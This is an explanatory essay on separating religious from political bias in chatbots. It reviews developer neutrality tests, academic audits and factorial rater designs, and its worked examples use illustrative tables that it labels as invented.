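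A federal proposal would give party affiliation more weight. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Senator Blackburn's office called for checking high-risk AI for bias based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation". Her office's later *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* specified third-party audits. The bill had not been formally introduced when the law firm Manatt reviewed it in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

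Most of these rules concern decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They don't clearly require a chatbot to mention prayer to a grieving user, so critics shouldn't present the omission study as proof of illegal discrimination.

### When does it make sense to combine them?

The best argument for treating religious and political skew as one is that they coincide on some subjects. On The Economist's question about teaching children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, ChatGPT generally agreed, Grok disagreed, and Claude set out both sides. A conservative Christian could fairly object to ChatGPT's answer on both religious and political grounds, and an answer like Claude's might meet both objections. Abortion is similar, since a model that refused to explain the case against it would fail many religious users and many Republicans for the same reason.

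Many voters also encounter religious and political skew together. Quartz reports that at a lunch in Washington, Amodei presented Claude to about two dozen conservative thought leaders as the most ethical chatbot available. They asked whether its ethics were Christian, Aristotelian or Nietzschean, and he said he wasn't sure. An audience like that judges whether conservatives can trust a chatbot partly by its religious outlook. Some companies also sell chatbots that combine the two. According to a summary of the New York Times article *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* by Myers and Thompson (2025), the makers of Arya and Enoch designed them to promote Christian nationalism.

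Combining the two is therefore reasonable when someone wants to know how a model looks to conservative Christians in the United States, or how it handles a subject on which their faith and party agree. A person who has evidence of both skews may also criticize both together. The case for combining them is weaker for other groups, even on these subjects. Many devout Democrats opposed abortion and same-sex marriage in Pew's 2014 survey, and in the Mechanical Turk survey atheists were more permissive on abortion than religious people with the same politics.

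An answer also isn't religious just because religious people agree with it. Grok defended its answer on gender by citing "biology, science, and observable reality", without mentioning God. A Christian conservative might agree with the conclusion, but an atheist conservative could have given the same reasons.

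## How can evaluators and developers tell the two apart?

OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their models treat the left and the right alike, but neither company mentions religion in its account of the test. A model can do well on such a test and still leave religion out of its advice to a grieving widow. An evaluator can separate the two skews by varying a user's religion and politics independently and reporting results for every combination. The studies closest to this design varied both traits but never combined them.

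### What developers' neutrality tests cover

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. The five questions on each topic range from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models tested, graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason.

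By this measure, the GPT-5 models were about 30 percent less biased than their predecessors. One of the five faults, uneven coverage, includes leaving out a legitimate viewpoint, so the grader could mark down an answer about young mothers for ignoring faith. But OpenAI told the grader to penalise political bias, so it may not penalise a missing religious perspective.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposing political sides, such as Democratic and Republican positions on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and recorded refusals and acknowledgements of the other side. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, Anthropic's two models in 94 and 95 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic's *An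 update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the public documentation for the test, sorts the topics into 60 broad categories and names education policy, police reform and abortion as examples. The closest Anthropic's account comes to religion is a character trait the company has used in training, under which Claude should respect "traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views. That trait concerns moral traditionalism, and a model could satisfy it without ever mentioning God.

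Developers also had a political reason to focus on left and right. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*). Fortune (2025) linked the timing of Anthropic's test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder wrote that the rule had probably prompted such tests, though Anthropic did not say so.

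Whether a demand for ideological neutrality covers religion depends on what counts as an ideology. A contractor that instructed its model to promote Christianity would break the rule on most readings. A model that never mentions prayer is harder to classify, because its developer may not have intended the omission and no party clearly gains from it.

### How a model can pass and still omit religion

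Anthropic's grader has three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives the third option a probability above one half. Anything missing from both answers therefore tends not to affect the result. Suppose a user requests one essay in favour of legal abortion and one against it. If both essays rely on medical evidence and secular philosophy, and are equally good, the pair passes even though neither mentions a religious argument. The omission would affect the result only if it made one essay noticeably weaker.

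Much personal advice can't be tested by comparing responses to left-wing and right-wing versions of a prompt. A widow's question about grief, for example, has no such versions. Agreement between graders doesn't help either, because their instructions are about politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, which is good evidence only that they apply those instructions in the same way.

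Figures for all of a chatbot's traffic can also make an omission look trivial. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, partly because users rarely raise political subjects. If one answer in 1,000 were about grief or forgiveness, and the model left religion out of 90 percent of those, the omission would affect only 0.09 percent of all answers but most people who asked about those subjects.

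The developers' written rules seem to have the same gap. Anthropic says Claude's constitution sets out the principle of treating political viewpoints with equal depth. The company trains Claude towards this principle, repeats it in its Claude.ai instructions, and tests for it before each launch. Wingate and colleagues found almost nothing about religion in Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules, though they read the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and the reorganised version may differ.

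Wingate and colleagues recommend explicit, defensible policies on religion rather than whatever habits a model picks up in training. Such a policy might specify when a model should offer a religious perspective and when it should wait for the user to ask.

### Tests that count religion as politics

Some evaluators include religion but treat it as part of politics. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) uses "ideological" for both political and religious views. Its method is meant to detect whether a company has quietly steered its model. An auditor asks the model the same open-ended questions at different times, converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and checks whether the answers have changed more than chance would explain.

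Kröger and Barkett tested this by giving models hidden instructions, such as to be a Christian who believes in the truth of the Bible. The method correctly classified 95 to 98 percent of cases with questions about religion, depending on the model, and 98 to 100 percent with questions about politics and instructions to believe a conspiracy theory.

Those two experiments kept religion and politics apart, but a third used Grok 4's real instructions and questions designed to reveal political, social and religious views together. The method got all 50 cases right, but when a test with mixed questions flags a change, the result can't show whether xAI altered Grok's answers on immigration, on God or on both. An auditor could find out by running the religious and political questions as two tests. Using both tests on every kind of steering would also show whether telling a model to be Christian changes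 its answers about taxes.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assigns whole religions to political sides. Its test compares how a model treats matched topics, such as socialism and capitalism, and pairs Islam as a left-wing topic with Christianity as a right-wing one. In the paper's main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering to criticise particular doctrines and practices instead. Christians could fairly complain about this difference, but calling it left-wing assumes that the model is protecting Islam for political reasons.

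An evaluator could test that assumption by asking the model to critique conservative Islam, liberal Islam, conservative Christianity and liberal Christianity. If its critiques were gentler on both kinds of Islam, the bias would be religious. If they were gentler on the liberal branch of each faith, the bias would be political or moral.

Phan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat opposing political topics consistently. In a separate test, the trained model valued the lives of people of different religions more equally than before. The training may have dealt with religion directly, because the researchers count religions as political topics, so the result doesn't establish that reducing a political skew also reduces a religious one.

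Other researchers draw the boundary differently. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) lists "religion and public life" among 15 possible political subjects for left, right and neutral questions. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) puts the existence of God and the afterlife in a philosophical group, separate from 15 topics on values and politics and 11 on Brazil's economy. The second arrangement is more useful for separating the skews because an evaluator can compare a model's answers about God with its answers about a wealth tax. It doesn't isolate moral traditionalism, though, because it groups abortion and gay marriage with gun rights and Brazilian elections.

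Political and religious questions can overlap even when they are labeled separately. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) has different questions for political and religious characters in Bangladesh. But the religious questions cover political Islam and trust in parties, so a character's answers to them would partly reflect politics.

### Crossing religion with politics

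For a cleaner test, evaluators can ask a model the same question as four kinds of user: religious and left-wing, religious and right-wing, secular and left-wing, and secular and right-wing. One user might write, "I go to Mass every week, and I'd like higher taxes to pay for better public services," and then ask for advice about grief. Only the self-description differs between the four messages. Stating a specific economic view works better than using the word "left-wing", which doesn't make clear what the user thinks about abortion.

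The evaluator scores every answer and fits the equation

outcome = a + b × religiosity + c × politics + d × (religiosity × politics),

where religiosity is 1 for a religious user and 0 for a secular one, and politics is 1 for a right-wing user and 0 for a left-wing one. The table gives invented results for two outcomes.

| User | Grief advice that mentions religion | Tax answers that favour lower taxes |
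|---|---|---|
| Secular, left-wing | 8% | 30% |
| Secular, right-wing | 12% | 60% |
| Religious, left-wing | 38% | 32% |
| Religious, right-wing | 52% | 62% |

For grief advice, a is 8, the figure for secular left-wing users. The effect of religiosity among left-wing users is b, which is 38 − 8, or 30 points. The effect of politics among secular users is c, which is 12 − 8, or 4 points. If the two effects simply added up, the figure for religious right-wing users would be 8 + 30 + 4, or 42 percent. It is 52 percent, so d, the interaction, is 10 points. Because of the interaction, b is the effect of religiosity only among left-wing users. The effect is 40 points among right-wing users, and the average over both political groups is 35.

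A large b isn't necessarily a fault here, since someone who attends Mass every week may welcome a mention of prayer. The political effects are more suspicious, because there is no obvious reason to mention religion more often to a right-wing atheist than to a left-wing one. The interaction suggests that the model responds to left-wing believers as if their faith mattered less to them.

For the tax answers, b is 2, c is 30 and d is 0. The model's answers change with the user's politics but hardly at all with their religion. A developer might still worry that the model tells people what they want to hear about taxes, but that is a separate problem from religious skew.

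An evaluator who tested only the two stereotypes, the religious right-winger and the secular left-winger, would find a gap of 44 points in the grief advice. That gap is b + c + d, and the evaluator could not separate the three terms without testing the other two users.

It also helps to describe some users by only one trait and some by neither, which makes nine kinds of user in all. Users who state both traits can't show whether the model infers one from the other. If users who mention only weekly Mass get more answers in favour of lower taxes than users who mention nothing, the model is inferring politics from religion. The users who mention nothing also show the model's default behaviour.

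### Studies that varied both traits

For *Auditing Political Bias in Text Generation by GPT-4*, Das, Ahmed and Guha (2025) gave GPT-4o 2,235 online posts about Bengali politics and told it to reply as a Bengali. In different runs, the character was left-wing, right-wing, Muslim, Hindu, Bangladeshi, Indian or simply Bengali. The researchers represented each reply as a point in a 512-dimensional space where texts with similar meanings are close together. Replies from the plain Bengali character were closer to the left-wing replies than to the right-wing ones.

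The researchers then compared directions in this space. If making the character Muslim moves a reply in much the same direction as making the character left-wing, the model associates Muslims with the left. For the Muslim character, the shift matched the left-wing direction significantly better than the right-wing one (p = 0.0072, so a difference this large would be rare if there were no real effect). For the Hindu character, there was no detectable difference between the two matches (p = 0.73). Neither religion produced a detectable shift to the right, although an American stereotype of religious people would predict one.

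The Muslim result is fragile. Das and colleagues made four such comparisons with a significance threshold of 0.01. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which would lower it to 0.0025, and the Muslim result's p-value of 0.0072 is above that. The researchers report p-values but not the size of the shifts. Finding an effect for one religion and not the other also doesn't show that the two effects differ.

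Another problem is that the instructions invited political replies by describing religious characters as people whose "political perspectives are deeply shaped by" their religion. The audit also can't estimate the interaction between religion and politics, because it included no left-wing Hindu or right-wing Muslim characters.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) uses factorial surveys, a sociological method well suited to this problem. Respondents judge short descriptions of imaginary people whose traits vary systematically. A regression then estimates how much the judgment changes when one trait changes and the others stay the same. The researchers point out that without this separation, a test of nationality bias could pick up religious bias if nationality and religion are correlated in its examples.

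They gave four of these surveys to roughly 500 people each and to 11 open models. One, in German, varied religion along with traits such as nationality and employment, and asked how socially close the respondent could be to the person described. Another, in English, varied US party registration along with gender, race and education, and asked how likely the respondent would be to hire the person described.

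German respondents were less willing to be close to Muslims, while some models rated non-religious people below Muslims. On hiring, one small Qwen model rated registered Republicans 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale. But religion and party were never in the same survey, so we can't tell from these results how a model would treat a Muslim Republican. The regressions also left out interactions between traits, which Weeber and colleagues say would be easy to add.

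Weeber and colleagues' main finding is a warning for anyone who writes user descriptions. Models trained to follow instructions often favoured marginalised groups that the survey named outright, but stereotypes returned in tests that mentioned groups less explicitly. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, all 11 models leaned towards stereotypical answers about religion, and they continued passages about Islam more toxically than passages about Christianity. Weeber and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to respond favourably to certain labels, but they did not examine the training.

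Evaluators should therefore also signal traits indirectly. For example, "I've just got back from Friday prayers" implies that a user is Muslim. But indirect cues can easily signal both religion and politics. A user who mentions a pro-life march reveals something about their morals and probably their politics, and hints at their religion. Before using a cue, an evaluator could ask a few dozen people to guess the writer's religion and politics from it, and drop any cue that changes both guesses.

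### Recruiting and weighting raters

The same equation works for raters, with the rater's religiosity and politics replacing the user's. It requires a pool that includes all four groups. Weighting on party alone leaves much of a religious skew, and weighting on religion and party separately can also fail.

In a population like the invented one used earlier to explain correlation, 35 percent of people are religious and right-wing, 15 percent are religious and left-wing, 15 percent are secular and right-wing, and 35 percent are secular and left-wing. A pool of 100 raters could have 45, 5, 5 and 45 people in those groups. Half of the pool would be religious and half would be right-wing, as in the population, so weighting the pool separately by religion and by politics would change nothing. Yet the pool would have only a third as many religious left-wingers as it should.

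Weighting on the joint distribution, meaning the share of each combination, fixes this. Each of the 10 people in the two rare groups counts as 3, and everyone else counts as about 0.78. This reduces precision, because the 100 weighted raters are only about as informative as 69 unweighted ones. Weighting could not help if a pool contained no religious left-wingers, so developers would have to recruit some first.

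Reporting only averages for the left and the right can mislead readers, even if the developer has weighted the pool well. The next table shows invented approval rates for the same population.

| Raters | Share of population | Approve of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, left-wing | 15% | 50% |
| Religious, right-wing | 35% | 52% |
| Secular, left-wing | 35% | 75% |
| Secular, right-wing | 15% | 73% |

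Overall, 67.5 percent of left-wing raters approve, compared with 58.3 percent of right-wing raters, but among equally religious raters, left and right differ by only 2 points. The large difference is between secular and religious raters, and it looks political only because a larger share of right-wing raters are religious. A developer who saw only the overall figures would probably start correcting a left-wing bias. If the four groups were the same size, left and right would both average 62.5 percent, and the model would appear neutral despite a gap of more than 20 points between secular and religious raters.

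Stray and colleagues judged neutrality by approval. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 policy issues and had them rate an AI answer on each. An answer counts as neutral if both sides approve of it about equally and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 from the more liberal side and 0.60 from the more conservative side. Answers with one paragraph for each side averaged 0.69 and 0.68.

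The researchers divided people by their position on each issue instead of by party. This was sensible because positions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the general liberal-conservative axis. The researchers also criticise developers' tests for using only that axis and for being opaque, although the second criticism hardly fits Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. An evaluator could similarly divide raters by religiosity and look for advice on grief that both groups approve of.

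### Small groups, foreign politics and preaching

A crossed design needs many more raters than a simple comparison of left and right. Even in Stray and colleagues' study, each of the 1,600 answers had only about 19 raters. If those raters resembled the people in Pew's 2023-24 religion survey, about 10 percent would be highly religious Democrats and 6 percent Republicans with low religiosity, so a typical answer would have about two of the former and one of the latter. Pooling the questions helps, since each of the study's eight kinds of answer would then have more than 200 ratings from Republicans with low religiosity. The interaction between party and religiosity is the hardest part to measure. With four equal groups, its margin of error is twice that of the average effect of religiosity, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many ratings.

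Simulated users are much cheaper. Asking a model 150 questions with each of the nine descriptions would take 1,350 requests, half as many as Anthropic's test. But repeating a question adds less information than writing a new one, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

Left and right are also awkward categories outside the United States. Anthropic acknowledges that its test focuses on American politics, and Das and colleagues note that a single left-right scale may miss important differences in South Asia. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear across regions, but that doesn't mean the same issues divide people everywhere. An evaluator in India could use a contested local policy for the political factor and a locally suitable measure of religiosity, since weekly attendance at services measures religiosity better among Christians than among Hindus.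 For questions about abortion or marriage, moral traditionalism should be a third factor, which doubles the number of groups to eight.

Training a model to mention religion may annoy people who don't want to hear about it. Wingate and colleagues, who favour offering religious perspectives as an option, accept that developers may reasonably worry about appearing to proselytise. A crossed test measures this risk directly because it includes secular users. A developer could set a maximum rate of religious mentions for those users and a minimum rate for religious users.

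The test should also include questions where religion doesn't belong. Wingate and colleagues' instructions for choosing questions include examples to discard, such as "Are kids good judges of character?" A model that cited scripture in reply to those would be bringing up religion too readily.

Stray and colleagues' results give some reason to expect tolerance. On average, answers that presented both sides lost less than 10 percent of a person's approval compared with answers that argued only for that person's side. On abortion, though, the loss was 26 percent among people on the conservative side, apparently because some objected to including the other side at all. Some atheists might react the same way to a sentence about prayer. A developer could find out by showing religious and secular raters the same advice on grief with and without that sentence.
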